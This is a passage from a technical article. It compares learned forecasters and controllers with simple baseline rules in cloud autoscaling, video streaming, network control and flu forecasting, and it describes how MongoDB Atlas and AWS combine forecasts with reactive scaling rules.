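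A learned autoscaler that relies on a forecast can't act early unless the forecast contains information that the latest reading doesn't. Many researchers were using LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a type of neural network for sequences) to forecast cloud use when *Is Machine Learning Necessary for Cloud Resource Usage Forecasting?* (Christofidi, Papaioannou and Doudali, 2023) reported that the networks' output looked like their input shifted by one time step. The networks had in effect learned to repeat the last value.

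They then tested the forecast that use in five minutes would equal use now. On machines at Alibaba, the average error was 6.97% for processor use and below 4% for memory and disk. The errors are small because load rarely changes much in five minutes. MongoDB later compared its own forecaster with a last-value forecast.

A low average error of this kind is almost worthless for autoscaling, because the rare moments when load climbs quickly barely affect the average, and those are when an operator wants a forecast. A last-value forecast always predicts zero change, so K̂/K is zero and the reactive rule has to handle the entire rise.

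The finding had limits even then. Use is steadier for whole machines than for individual applications, which are what autoscalers usually manage, according to an article in Computer Architecture Today. In later work on a different problem, how much capacity a provider can safely overcommit, Christofidi and Doudali found that an existing predictor saved 2% of resources where an accurate one could have saved up to 61%, according to slides from ESwML (2024).

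Later studies used a harder baseline, which repeats the last day or week rather than the last reading. *Forecasting Algorithms for Intelligent Resource Scaling* (Diao, Horn and colleagues, 2024) studied 400 customer clusters of Amazon's data-warehouse service. For periods of high load, no single model consistently beat a copy of the previous week. The researchers' own combinations of models, designed for this data, did consistently beat it, with average errors 38–77% lower on the service's automatically sized clusters and 12–56% lower on fixed-size ones.

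General-purpose forecasters, trained on huge collections of unrelated data, did badly at first. Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, tested six on records from Huawei's cloud, and all six were less accurate than a forecast that repeated the previous day's values. The best model's forecasts were nearly identical to that simple forecast, with a median correlation of 0.9992 on one set of records.

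That verdict is now out of date on accuracy. In *CloudCons*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on data from Huawei, Microsoft and Google. One of them, Chronos 2, had between 0.69 and 0.88 times the error of a naive forecast. *Toto 2.0* (2026) shows that these models are still improving on server-monitoring data.

More accurate forecasts did not lead to better decisions, however. Zhang, Li and colleagues used the forecasts to pack virtual machines onto as few physical ones as possible. On Google's most regular data, a recent model called Moirai 2 and an older statistical method both filled the physical machines to 63.7% on average. Moirai 2's forecasting error was 14% lower, but its machines were overloaded 8.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the older method, because it underestimated the peaks that occur when many workloads rise together. Packing differs from autoscaling,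 but an autoscaler that underestimates peaks will also run short of servers.

### What simulator studies can show

Most of these comparisons used simulators, which are useful for exposing bad comparisons. If replacing one rule removes nearly all of a learned autoscaler's advantage while everything else stays the same, the advantage didn't come from learning, even if the simulator leaves out details of real clusters.

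Khilji and colleagues argue that a comparison between two controllers in the same simulation holds whatever the simulation omits. It holds for that simulation, but an omission can favour one controller. A reactive rule's main weakness is that it has to wait for new servers to start, and Zhang and colleagues don't list start-up time among the calibration points for RLScale-Bench. A simulator in which new servers work immediately would make the threshold rule look better than it is.

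The results can also depend on parts of a simulator that its designers haven't described. Zhang and colleagues publish a formula for latency and add a penalty for overload. Their workloads peak at 300 requests a minute, and at that load on a single server, the formula alone gives 466 milliseconds, below the limit of 500. Every violation in the benchmark must therefore come from the overload penalty or the error rate, and the paper gives no equation for either.

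Liu and colleagues compared their simulator with a live Kubernetes system by replaying two of their records on it, three times for each controller. On the steadier record, both controllers met the 5% goal for violations, and BACC used 16.7% fewer servers than the rule. On the bursty record, the rule missed the goal all three times, averaging 9.72% violations, while BACC met it every time, averaging 4.34%. The simulator correctly predicted which controller would do better, but it underestimated how many servers BACC would need on the bursty record. It predicted 26% more than the rule, and BACC used 50% more.

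The live system ran on one machine with artificial requests, so it lacked the competing workloads and hardware failures of a large data centre. A randomised trial on real users, as researchers have run for video streaming, would be stronger evidence than a simulation or a replay.

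## How have learned systems fared outside their training conditions?

Researchers at Stanford University have run a trial on real users, which the autoscaling studies lack. Their website, Puffer, showed free live television and randomly assigned each visit to one of several streaming algorithms, without telling the viewer which. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports eight months of results from 2019. A simple rule did about as well as a policy trained in simulation, and a forecast trained on the site's own traffic did better than both.

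### Choosing the quality of a video

A streaming service cuts a video into short chunks and stores each in several versions. Puffer's chunks lasted about two seconds and came in ten versions, from about 200 to 5,500 kilobits per second. The viewer's player keeps a buffer of downloaded video, which on Puffer could hold up to 15 seconds. Sharper versions are larger, and if they take too long to download, the buffer runs empty and the picture freezes. This freeze is called a *stall* and is the streaming equivalent of a service violation.

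The simple rule in the trial, buffer-based control (BBA), is a queue trigger whose main input is the number of seconds of video left in the buffer. It does not estimate the connection's current or future speed. Suppose it fetches the smallest version when the buffer is below 3 seconds, allows the largest above 12, and raises the limit linearly in between. At 7.5 seconds, the limit is 2,850 kilobits per second, and the rule picks the best-looking version within that limit.

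The buffer is the headroom, and the lag is the time until the next choice takes effect. On a good connection, the lag is a couple of seconds at most, which the buffer easily covers. But the lag grows when the connection slows sharply, because the player has to wait for the chunk it is already downloading. A two-second chunk at 2,850 kilobits per second contains 5.7 megabits. If the connection drops to 0.5 megabits per second just as the download starts, the chunk takes 11.4 seconds to download. With 7.5 seconds of video in the buffer, playback freezes for almost four seconds.

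*Pensieve* is a learned policy, a neural network that picks the next chunk itself. It was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed recorded connection speeds. *Fugu* combines a learned forecast with a classical controller, *model predictive control*. Its neural network estimates how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, and the controller uses these estimates to plan five chunks ahead, replanning after each chunk. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu's network every day on the previous 14 days of Puffer's traffic.

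Fugu's planner gives each chunk this score:

quality − change in quality − 100 × seconds of stalling

The forecast affects only the last term, the penalty for stalling. Fugu uses a range of possible download times, each with a probability, instead of a single estimate. Suppose the buffer holds 5 seconds of video, and a chunk has a 90% chance of arriving in 1 second and a 10% chance of taking 6. The average stall is then 0.1 seconds, which lowers the score by 10 points. That is large compared with typical picture quality, which scores about 16, so Fugu would normally choose a smaller version of the chunk.

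The trial also tested the same planner with a hand-written forecast, the harmonic mean of the last five measured speeds. This combination came in a standard version (MPC-HM) and a more cautious one (RobustMPC-HM). The results below cover 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing. Picture quality is measured in decibels as similarity to the original, and higher is better.

| Algorithm | Learned part | Time stalled | Picture quality |
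|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | None | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| MPC-HM | None | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | None | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | Whole policy, from simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | Forecast, from live data | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

BBA, the simple rule, stalled for 6.8 seconds per hour of viewing and Pensieve for 6.1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this trial. BBA also had better picture quality, so an operator would have no reason, based on these results, to prefer Pensieve. Fugu stalled for 4.7 seconds per hour, about a third less than BBA, and its picture quality was slightly better. RobustMPC-HM stalled least but had the worst picture quality, so only Fugu beat BBA on both measures.

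Comparing Fugu with MPC-HM best shows what learning contributed, because the two share a planner and a scoring formula but differ in the forecast. Stalling was 0.22% with MPC-HM and 0.13% with Fugu.

Not every learned forecast would have helped. When Yan and colleagues replaced Fugu's neural network with a linear model on the live site, Fugu stalled 2.5 times as much. A version that used only the most likely download time stalled five times as much, although that test covered just 39 days of viewing. Either increase would have made Fugu stall more than BBA.

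### Why small improvements are hard to detect

Only 4% of the streams had any stalls. Slow connections accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of the stalls, so an algorithm's average depends heavily on how many slow connections it happens to get.

Even with at least 2.5 years of viewing for each algorithm, the 95% margin of error on stalling was between ±13% and ±21%. These margins shrink roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so a single year would give about ±21% to ±33%. Yan and colleagues therefore conclude that a year of viewing per algorithm is not enough to detect a 20% reduction in stalling. Earlier studies, which used recorded speeds or live tests lasting hours or days, had claimed overall improvements of 3% to 25%.

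Pensieve stalled about 11% less than BBA, which is well within the margin of error, so the trial can't rule out a modest difference in either direction. Fugu stalled 32% less than BBA, which is outside the margin.

Noise also makes it hard to train a policy directly on live viewers. Reinforcement learning has to detect the effects of small changes in behaviour, and Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes about two years of viewing to distinguish two algorithms that differ by 15%. Training a model to predict download times is much easier because every downloaded chunk provides a measured time to compare with the prediction.

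### Training data from the wrong place

Pensieve had beaten BBA and both hand-written planners in its developers' own tests. Distribution shift is one likely reason for the different result on Puffer. Pensieve learned from records of American broadband and Norwegian mobile connections, and the speeds in the broadband records differed markedly from those of Puffer's viewers.

Yan and colleagues tested the effect of training data more directly with Fugu. They trained a copy in an emulator, software that used the broadband records to imitate a network. With real viewers, this copy did far worse than the Fugu trained on live data and worse than every other algorithm in that comparison. Both versions had the same design, so the failure came from the training environment.

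Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on connection speeds recorded on Puffer itself and ran another trial for a month. Pensieve improved but still performed significantly worse than BBA. A likely explanation is that a recorded speed depends partly on the size of the chunk and on competing traffic, and a simulator that replays the record leaves out this dependence.

The test was also somewhat unfair to Pensieve, which is designed for a high bit rate. The other algorithms were designed for picture quality and received the quality of every version as an input. This could explain some of Pensieve's deficit in picture quality, but BBA also had a higher average bit rate than Pensieve.

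Copies of Fugu trained between February and May 2019 did as well as the one retrained daily, even up to 11 months later. Yan and colleagues call daily retraining overkill, though they acknowledge that Puffer's audience may not have changed much. Fugu could still perform worse for a new group of viewers on unfamiliar networks.

### Newer policies, at home and abroad

Learned policies have since beaten the simple rule, BBA, on Puffer. *Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues, 2025) analysed 23,236 hours of viewing from March 2025 and found that two newer policies, Maguro and Unagi, outperformed Fugu, while BBA came last. Maguro and Unagi both learned in a simulator from Puffer's records, so the retrained Pensieve's failure did not reflect a general limit on this kind of training.

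Hoffman and colleagues then tested the algorithms on servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai, and paid 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch video. Maguro stalled 277% more than Fugu, and Unagi 265% more. BBA stalled about as little as Fugu but had lower picture quality. Fugu was also outside its training conditions, since this copy had learned from American viewers in February 2019. Hoffman and colleagues attribute its resilience to the combination of a learned forecast with a classical planner.

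The test was small, with 510 hours of viewing across four algorithms, and only 20 of those hours came from the Mumbai server. The average viewer watched for less than three minutes. Stalls were much more common than on Puffer and therefore easier to measure, so the nearly fourfold difference is probably real. The apparent tie between BBA and Fugu is less certain.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about Puffer's later results. The February 2019 copy of Fugu, which was never retrained, stalled about half as much in February 2025 as it had six years earlier. Hoffman and colleagues suspect *survivorship bias*, meaning that viewers with bad connections gave up on the site while those with good ones stayed. If so, Puffer has gradually become an easier test because it has fewer of the connections on which algorithms differ most.

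### Searching for the worst conditions

A live trial tests only the conditions that happen to occur. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) searched for conditions in which learned controllers perform worse than they need to. They applied their system, REGUARD, to Pensieve, to Sage, which decides how fast a computer sends data over a network, and to Park, which assigns incoming jobs to servers.

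A search for low scores alone would mostly find broken networks, on which every controller fails. REGUARD therefore looks for high *regret*, which for a given set of conditions e is

R(e) = J(best reference method, e) − J(learned controller, e)

where J is the total score. Suppose a link slows to 1 megabit per second, and the learned controller achieves 0.8 while the best simple rule achieves 0.9. The regret is only 0.1. If the learned controller achieves 6 on a healthy link where the rule achieves 100, the regret is 94. The search is itself a reinforcement-learning program. It changes the bandwidth, packet loss or job sizes step by step, and its reward is the regret that results.

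In the conditions that REGUARD found, Sage scored 63.8% lower on average than the best of three hand-designed methods, compared with 1.7% lower on ordinary network records. In one example, a fast link occasionally lost packets. Sage slowed down sharply after each loss and achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, one of the hand-designed methods, which kept the link nearly full. Sage was also slow to recover when a link slowed down and then returned to full speed. After the longest slow period in another test, BBR allowed more than 1,000 packets in transit within 0.95 seconds, while Sage took 1.85 seconds to allow more than 100.

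Park's average gap in completion time was 43.5%, compared with 0.3% on ordinary workloads. It sent 76.3% of jobs to one slow server, up from 5.6% on ordinary workloads, even though at least one fast server was idle for 98% of its decisions. A simple rule that sends each job to the server where it should finish soonest sent 80.6% of the same jobs to fast servers.

Hè and colleagues summarise the losses for all three controllers as 43–64%, but that range describes only Sage and Park. They report Pensieve's gap on a logarithmic scale and measure it against an oracle that knows the upcoming bandwidth, which no real controller does. A large gap from this oracle doesn't show that a simple rule such as BBA would have done better.

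Some of Pensieve's test conditions were too poor for any controller to deliver watchable video. In the most extreme mismatch, the connection ran at 1 kilobit per second. Pensieve chose a version of the video that needs 4,300 kilobits per second, and the oracle chose one that needs 300. Even with the oracle's choice, each second of video would take five minutes to download. Regret does not exclude such cases, because the penalty grows with every second of stalling and the difference between two unwatchable results can therefore be enormous.

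A search for worst cases doesn't estimate how common they are. If Sage met conditions like these 0.1% of the time and ordinary ones otherwise, its average deficit would rise only from 1.7% to about 1.8%. If it met them 10% of the time, the average deficit would be 7.9%. An operator would need records from the network to know which figure is closer.

The comparison also favours the simple methods. REGUARD picks the best of them for each set of conditions after seeing the results, while an operator has to choose one in advance. REGUARD also doesn't search for conditions in which the method an operator had chosen would do far worse than Sage.

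The search is also not exhaustive. Hè and colleagues prove that the regret it finds is within ε + δ of the true worst case, where ε is how far the search fell short of the best result it could have found and δ is how far the reference method fell short of the best one in its class. Neither is known in practice, so the largest gap found for Sage, 70.2%, is a lower bound on its worst case.

### Repairs made of thresholds

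REGUARD also uses the failures to build a backstop. It compares the learned controller's choices with those of the better method, identifies the readings at which the controller went wrong, and derives rules that combine several thresholds. One rule for Sage has roughly this form:

- packet loss is in the highest 5% of ordinary readings;
- delay is in the lowest 25%;
- the recent delivery rate is in the lowest 10%.

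If all three conditions hold, Sage should send faster. Congestion creates queues, which increase delay, so high loss with low delay suggests that the link is dropping packets for some other reason. For Pensieve, a similar rule keeps the video below 750 kilobits per second when the buffer is low, recent downloads have been slow and the next chunk is large. When no rule applies, the system follows the learned controller's choice.

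The first set of rules closed 85.0% of the gap for Pensieve, 80.0% for Sage and 79.1% for Park. For Sage, that would reduce a deficit of 63.8% to about 13%. The rules also reduced the small remaining gaps under ordinary conditions by 19% to 36%. Retraining the controllers on difficult conditions was much riskier. In the worst case, it increased Sage's gap under ordinary conditions about fifteenfold, because a neural network uses the same weights for all conditions and a change that helps in some can hurt in others.

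Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controllers, which is a harder test than replaying the old failures. The average gap for Sage was 15.3% after the first set of rules. They derived new rules from the additional failures and searched again, and the gap fell to 3.8%. A further round made almost no difference. As before, the search may have missed worse cases.

The resulting backstop is simple to run and easy for an operator to read, but its thresholds are percentiles of ordinary readings, so they can become unsuitable if ordinary conditions change. The image service's queue limit became unsuitable in the same way when the service began to accept large photographs. Hè and colleagues also tested the rules only in simulators and emulators, where Pensieve had looked better than BBA before the trial on Puffer.

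### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

Google Flu Trends is a well-known case of a learned forecast that was less accurate than a very simple one. From 2008 to 2015, it used Google searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers started with 50 million common searches and selected the 45 whose frequency best matched official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for 2003 to 2007. The CDC publishes each week's figure on the following Friday, while Google's estimate was ready about a day after the week ended.

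The simple alternative uses the latest official figure as its forecast. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) calls this the recency heuristic and compares the two methods from March 2007 to August 2015. Their *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* adds another simple method, which takes the latest figure and adds 44% of the most recent weekly change. If the last two figures were 2.0% and 2.5%, it would predict 2.72%. The errors below are averages in percentage points.

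| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Latest figure plus 44% of the latest change | 0.17 |
| Latest official figure | 0.20 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 |
| Figure from a year earlier | 0.73 |
| Always zero | 1.80 |

Google's error was nearly twice that of the recency rule. Part of the difference arises because the rule used corrected official figures, which were not yet available when it would have made its predictions. For the weeks that have figures as first published, using those figures gives errors of 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google.

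Google's learned flu forecast failed during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The virus reached the United States in spring, but the training data contained only seasonal flu, which peaks in winter. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that visits for flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% in the first wave, while Google's estimate reached only 1.5%. Over the whole wave, Google's estimate captured just 3% of the illness above the normal seasonal level.

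*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC researchers, examined the failure and found that search behaviour had changed as well as the season. Almost half of the search volume in the original model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and during the pandemic people searched for these less than the number of flu cases would have suggested. This goes beyond covariate shift, because the same volume of searches corresponded to more illness than before. The correlation between Google's estimates and the official figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave.

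Google launched a new Flu Trends model in September 2009, using about 160 search terms. Its estimates for the first wave of the 2009 pandemic had a correlation of 0.95 with official figures, but that wave was part of its training data. For the autumn wave, it estimated that flu-like illness peaked at 7.1% of doctor visits, reasonably close to the official 7.7%. In the winter of 2012–13, it estimated a peak of 10.6% when the official peak was 6.1%. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that news reports prompted searches by people who weren't ill.

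The recency rule doesn't depend on the season or on what people search for. Its error is the change since the latest figure, so it misses the first week of an outbreak but starts to catch up as soon as the official figure rises. Katsikopoulos and colleagues don't give its average error for the pandemic alone, though their chart shows the rule following the outbreak. Its advantage came from using recent data, not from simplicity alone. Repeating the figure from a year earlier is just as simple, but that rule missed the pandemic and had almost twice Google's average error.

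In their *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Ben Taieb and Taylor object that the comparison covers only one data series and no other machine-learning or epidemic models. The objection is fair, because the comparison counts against Google's model but does not show that learned flu forecasts are generally worse than last week's figure.

There is also good evidence that the search data were useful when combined with official figures. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) trained a model to correct Google's estimates using official figures and search estimates from recent weeks. The correction reduced the average squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimate was closer to the final official figure than the CDC's first published figure was, and it was available several days earlier. Adding it to a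 standard statistical forecast also reduced errors one to four weeks ahead in every season studied and in all but two regions. The searches therefore contained information that recent official figures lacked, even though Google's own estimate was less accurate than repeating the latest official figure.

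## How do production autoscalers combine forecasts with reactive rules?

Production autoscalers commonly calculate capacity twice, once from a forecast and once from current measurements, and use the larger result. The forecast can add capacity early, and the reactive rule adds whatever the forecast missed. If the forecast is too high, the extra capacity stays until the forecast falls. MongoDB's cloud database service, Atlas, uses a cautious version of this design.

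### Resizing a database

MongoDB Atlas runs each customer's database on a *replica set*, a group of servers that hold copies of the same data. To give a database more power, Atlas replaces each server with a larger one from a list of sizes, or *tiers*, named M10, M20 and so on. Humeau and Davis (2024), in *Predictive Scaling in MongoDB Atlas, an Experiment*, say a replacement takes about 15 minutes. The reactive rule at the time moved a replica set up one tier after an hour of overload and down one tier after 24 hours of underload.

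On those figures, the lag was about 75 minutes to move a database up one tier and about two and a half hours to move it up two. MongoDB (2026) gives shorter waits of a few minutes for overload and a few hours for underload. The replacement still takes time, and a badly overloaded server can interfere with it.

In 2023, MongoDB's engineers built a prototype to see whether forecasts could start the process sooner. They trained models on one period of records from 10,000 randomly chosen replica sets and tested them on another. The prototype had a long-term forecaster, a short-term forecaster, an estimator and a planner.

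### What to forecast

When an autoscaler acts on a forecast of processor use, it changes the data that the next forecast depends on. Suppose a database on M40 servers reaches 90% processor use every Monday at nine. A forecaster that has learned the pattern predicts another 90%, so Atlas moves the database to M50 servers beforehand, and the same work uses only 60%. If the forecaster gives that 60% enough weight, it predicts no overload for the following Monday, Atlas leaves the database on M40 servers, and use reaches 90% again.

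To avoid this, the prototype forecast what MongoDB calls "customer-driven metrics", such as queries per second, open connections and the number of stored objects that queries scan per second. A customer who sends 9,000 queries a second to an M40 would normally send the same number to an M50. But a saturated server answers slowly, so the customer sends queries more slowly too. The recorded load is then lower than the actual demand at peaks, and a forecaster trained on these records will tend to predict too little demand.

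AWS avoids most of the problem while still using processor readings. Its predictive scaling can use a group's total processor use as the load and the average as the target, according to AWS's reference page *PredictiveScalingPredefinedMetricPair*. On the picture website, ten servers at 91% add up to 910%, and so do 13 servers at 70%, so adding servers doesn't erase the peak from the records. Saturation is again an exception, because ten servers can never add up to more than 1,000%. The method also assumes that all servers are equally powerful, and AWS warns that forecasts can be inaccurate for mixed groups.

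*Beating the Clock* (Rouker, 2025) describes how the scheduling company Calendly handles traffic that jumps on the hour and half-hour, when meetings are typically booked. Because its program starts slowly, Calendly gives Kubernetes both the live reading of how busy its worker threads are and last week's reading, shifted five minutes earlier so that new servers can start before the jump. Kubernetes calculates a server count from each reading and uses the higher.

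Early scaling makes this week's spike smaller, which weakens next week's warning. In Rouker's example, a spike that once took saturation to 40% reaches only 35% a week later. If the warning becomes too weak to trigger scaling, the live reading triggers it late. Users then wait, and the higher saturation restores the warning for the following week. Rouker prefers an occasional missed spike to permanent spare capacity, and reports that the most severe latency spikes disappeared after the change. This choice is reasonable only because the live reading still triggers scaling when the warning fails.

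### Two forecasters

The prototype's long-term forecaster learned from several weeks of data and predicted a few hours ahead. It split the history of each metric into a trend, a daily cycle, a weekly cycle and a remainder. It then extended each part into the future, using a simple statistical model for the remainder, and added the results. The engineers planned to retrain both forecasters every few minutes.

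This works only for databases whose load has a cycle. About 56% of replica sets had a daily cycle, though it was weak in more than half of those, and 24% had a weekly cycle. Humeau and Davis calculated each replica set's average percentage error and report the following medians.

| Metric | Seasonal replica sets | Non-seasonal replica sets |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3% | 50% |
| Query rate | 19% | 71% |
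| Scanned objects | 27% | 186% |

The prototype aimed to keep processor use at or below 75%. Suppose use rises in proportion to queries, and Atlas chooses a server that would run at exactly 75% under the forecast load. If the forecast is 19% below the true query rate, actual use is 75 ÷ 0.81, or about 93%, which is above the target but within capacity. If the forecast is 71% too low, the load is about two and a half times what the server can handle. The engineers considered the non-seasonal forecasts unusable.

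They therefore had the forecaster withhold its own predictions, a mechanism they called "self-censoring". The program calculates a confidence score from the forecaster's recent accuracy and uses the prediction only if the recent error has been small. Engineers don't have to sort thousands of databases into predictable and unpredictable ones, and if a database's regular pattern breaks down, the program stops using its forecasts after a run of errors.

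However, a check on recent errors can't detect a surprise before it happens. On the night of the viral link, a forecaster that has been accurate for weeks still has a high confidence score, so the autoscaler accepts its prediction of an ordinary night. Only the next predictions are tested more strictly. The check is most useful when the load is always erratic, or when a change lasts long enough for errors to accumulate.

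When the long-term forecast was unreliable, the prototype used a short-term forecaster instead, which extended the trend from the last hour or two of data. The engineers compared it with the last-value forecast, which had been hard to beat in earlier studies of cloud use. The short-term forecaster was more accurate 68% of the time and reduced the error by 29%.

That result is better for autoscaling than it may seem, because a trend forecast, unlike a last-value forecast, gives some warning of a steady climb. It gives no warning of a sudden jump, because there is no trend beforehand. The last-value forecast did at least as well in the other 32% of comparisons, perhaps because short fluctuations often reverse.

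### From demand to a server size

The *estimator* predicted processor use from the demand and the server size, so that the autoscaler could use query forecasts to choose a server. For example, it might calculate that the load expected in 20 minutes would take 90% of an M40's processor but 60% of an M50's. It was a set of decision trees that the engineers trained on 25 million moments sampled from across Atlas.

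MongoDB can't see its customers' queries or data, so the estimator relied on counts, and two databases with equal counts can need very different amounts of processing. Its error was under 7% for about 45% of replica sets. For another 42%, it was less accurate but still useful in extreme cases. The engineers excluded the remaining 13% from predictive scaling. The estimator is also exposed to distribution shift, because a new type of processor or a more efficient version of the database changes how much work a query takes. MongoDB planned to retrain it when either was introduced.

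The *planner* then chose the cheapest server size that should handle the next 15 minutes without exceeding 75%. In the example, that is the M50. Unlike the reactive rule, the planner could skip tiers and move a database down as soon as the forecast allowed.

| Average over the test period | Prototype | Reactive rule then in use |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the 75% target | 18.6% | 32.1% |
| Underuse | 18.3% | 28.3% |
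| Overuse | 0.4% | 3.8% |

The engineers estimated an average saving of 9 cents an hour per replica set, or about $790 a year. Overuse fell by 90%, but it was small to begin with. About three quarters of the total improvement came from reducing underuse, which suggests that moving to smaller servers sooner produced much of the benefit.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from prediction. The reactive rule moved one tier at a time and waited a long time between moves, so a faster reactive rule that could skip tiers might have achieved part of it. The figures are estimates from past records, not results from databases that the prototype controlled. Humeau and Davis listed live simulations as future work.

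### Forecasts that may only add capacity

The production version began to reach customers on 3 November 2025, according to MongoDB (2025). It uses different algorithms and new code, and its forecasts can only scale a database up. The reactive rule scales it down after a few hours of underload and handles surges that the forecast missed. Both stay between the smallest and largest tiers the customer set.

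This restriction removes the part of the prototype that probably saved the most money. A forecast that only adds capacity can't reduce the bill directly, although MongoDB's *Stay Ahead of the Spike* (2026) argues that customers can save by no longer paying for peak capacity all the time. In return, a wrong forecast does less damage. Davis and Humeau had warned in *Predictive Auto-Scaling at MongoDB* that a mistake by the algorithm "can be very costly". If the prototype had wrongly predicted a quiet afternoon, it could have moved a busy database to a smaller server, and the move back would have taken another quarter of an hour. In the production version, the worst direct result of a bad forecast is a few hours on a server that is too large.

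MongoDB's descriptions of reactive scaling differ. *Stay Ahead of the Spike* says that regular auto-scaling "responds immediately" to an unprecedented event. MongoDB's *Guidance for Atlas Scalability* describes a deliberate delay before scaling and says the mechanism works best when load grows or declines steadily. It recommends that customers who expect a launch or another large event move to bigger servers in advance. This guidance is more consistent with the 15 minutes it takes to replace a server. It also makes use of the customer's knowledge of the launch date, which a forecaster trained on past load cannot have.

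### The larger of two numbers

AWS has a more explicit rule for combining a forecast with a reactive policy. Each calculates a number of servers independently, and the group runs the larger number:

capacity = max(F, R)

F is the number of servers needed based on the forecast, and R is the number needed based on the reactive rule. In AWS's example, F is 8 and R is 10, so the group runs the larger number, 10. Withholding the forecast is equivalent to setting F to 0, so the group runs R servers.

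Suppose the picture website has eight servers handling 560 requests a second. At nine o'clock, the load jumps to 910. The target is again 70 requests a second per server, the limit is 100, and the lag is 4 minutes. The table compares three forecasts, each made early enough for any added servers to be ready at nine.

| Forecast load | Servers at nine | Servers after the reactive rule has acted | Result |
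|---|---|---|---|
| 910 (correct) | 13 | 13 | No queue, no surplus |
| 630 (too low) | 9 | 13 | 2,400 requests waiting after 4 minutes |
| 1,400 (too high) | 20 | 20 | Seven surplus servers |

Without a forecast, the site would have had eight servers when traffic jumped, and 26,400 requests would have been waiting after four minutes. The forecast of 630 predicted only a fifth of the rise but prevented more than nine tenths of the queue. With any forecast above 630, the site would have had at least ten servers ready and no queue.

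Because the autoscaler uses the larger of the two numbers, a low forecast can't leave the site with fewer servers than R, the number the reactive rule alone would have provided. Even if the forecast wrongly predicts a sharp fall in load, the autoscaler keeps the servers that the current load requires.

The result is also never smaller than F, so the reactive rule can't correct an overestimate. The 20 servers are less than half busy, but the rule's lower number has no effect while the forecast remains at 20. Even a forecaster that is right on average causes waste. If the site needs 13 servers every morning and the forecast alternates between 11 and 15, the site runs 13 servers one day and 15 the next. It averages 14 servers even though the forecast averages 13, because the rule corrects only the low forecasts.

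A maximum group size limits the waste when a forecast is too high. AWS can raise this maximum automatically when a forecast approaches it, but warns customers to be careful because the maximum doesn't come back down by itself. Forecasts that are too low are easier to miss because the reactive rule can mask them.

Horsfield and Sethi, in *Introducing Native Support for Predictive Scaling with Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, demonstrate the combination on a test application with an artificial load that repeats every day. With a reactive rule alone, the response time rose as high as 35 seconds during a steep morning increase. When AWS added a forecast, it started 40 servers in one step before the increase, the reactive rule added the nine that the forecast had missed, and the response time stayed below 0.02 seconds. AWS built this demonstration for its own product and used a load with a clear pattern,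 so it shows how the two parts work together but not how often real traffic is that regular.

AWS forecasts each hour's load for the next 48 hours, updates the forecast every six hours, and by default adds servers at the start of the hour for which it expects the load. Customers can have the servers start earlier so they have time to boot. But servers that start before a surge are idle at first, and a reactive rule would normally remove them. AWS therefore strongly recommends a warm-up period after each addition, during which the group doesn't shrink.

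### A floor during an outage

The combination can also protect a system from its reactive rule. *Predictive auto scaling engine* (Jacobson, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), a patent Netflix applied for in October 2013, describes a forecast that sets a minimum number of running copies of a program. A reactive rule can add copies above that minimum but can't reduce the number below it. The patent doesn't name Scryer, Netflix's early predictive autoscaler, and it sets out possible designs, so it isn't evidence of exactly what Netflix ran.

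The minimum number of servers matters when a fault, rather than a fall in demand, cuts traffic. Suppose the picture website has 13 servers and a load of 910 requests a second, and a network fault keeps most visitors away for ten minutes. The load falls to 140, for which the Kubernetes formula gives two servers. Kubernetes waits five minutes before it removes the other 11, which is long enough for a short fault but not for this one. When the visitors return, the two servers can handle only 200 requests a second, and four minutes later 170,400 requests are waiting.

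Recovery would also be slow because, with both servers now at 100%, the formula gives only three servers (2 × 100 ÷ 70, rounded up), however long the queue is. If a forecast of 13 servers had set the minimum, the site would have kept all its servers through the fault.

AWS's larger-of-two rule has the same effect, although AWS doesn't present it as protection against outages. MongoDB's production scaler has similar protection because its reactive rule scales down only after a few hours of underload, which is much longer than a ten-minute fault.

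The floor holds only if the forecast ignores the dip. The patent describes two ways to do this. The system can leave isolated anomalies out of the history the forecaster learns from. It can also treat a difference between current load and the historical pattern as an anomaly if it exceeds a set amount, and plan from history alone.

That second provision is risky under distribution shift, because at first a lasting change looks the same as a fault. If a large customer leaves for good, the minimum stays too high, and the operator pays for unneeded servers until the forecaster has learned the new pattern. This could take a while, since AWS's forecaster uses up to 14 days of data. If load has risen for good, a forecast based on history will be too low, and service will be poor for a few minutes until the reactive rule adds servers.

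The patent allows forecasts to remove capacity as well as add it, which AWS and MongoDB do not now allow. It also describes how to schedule additions when copies of a service take a long time to start. Suppose a service will need ten extra copies in one hour and a total of 20 extra in two hours, and each takes 45 minutes to start. The system starts the first ten after 15 minutes and the other ten after 75 minutes.

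### When the forecast is wrong

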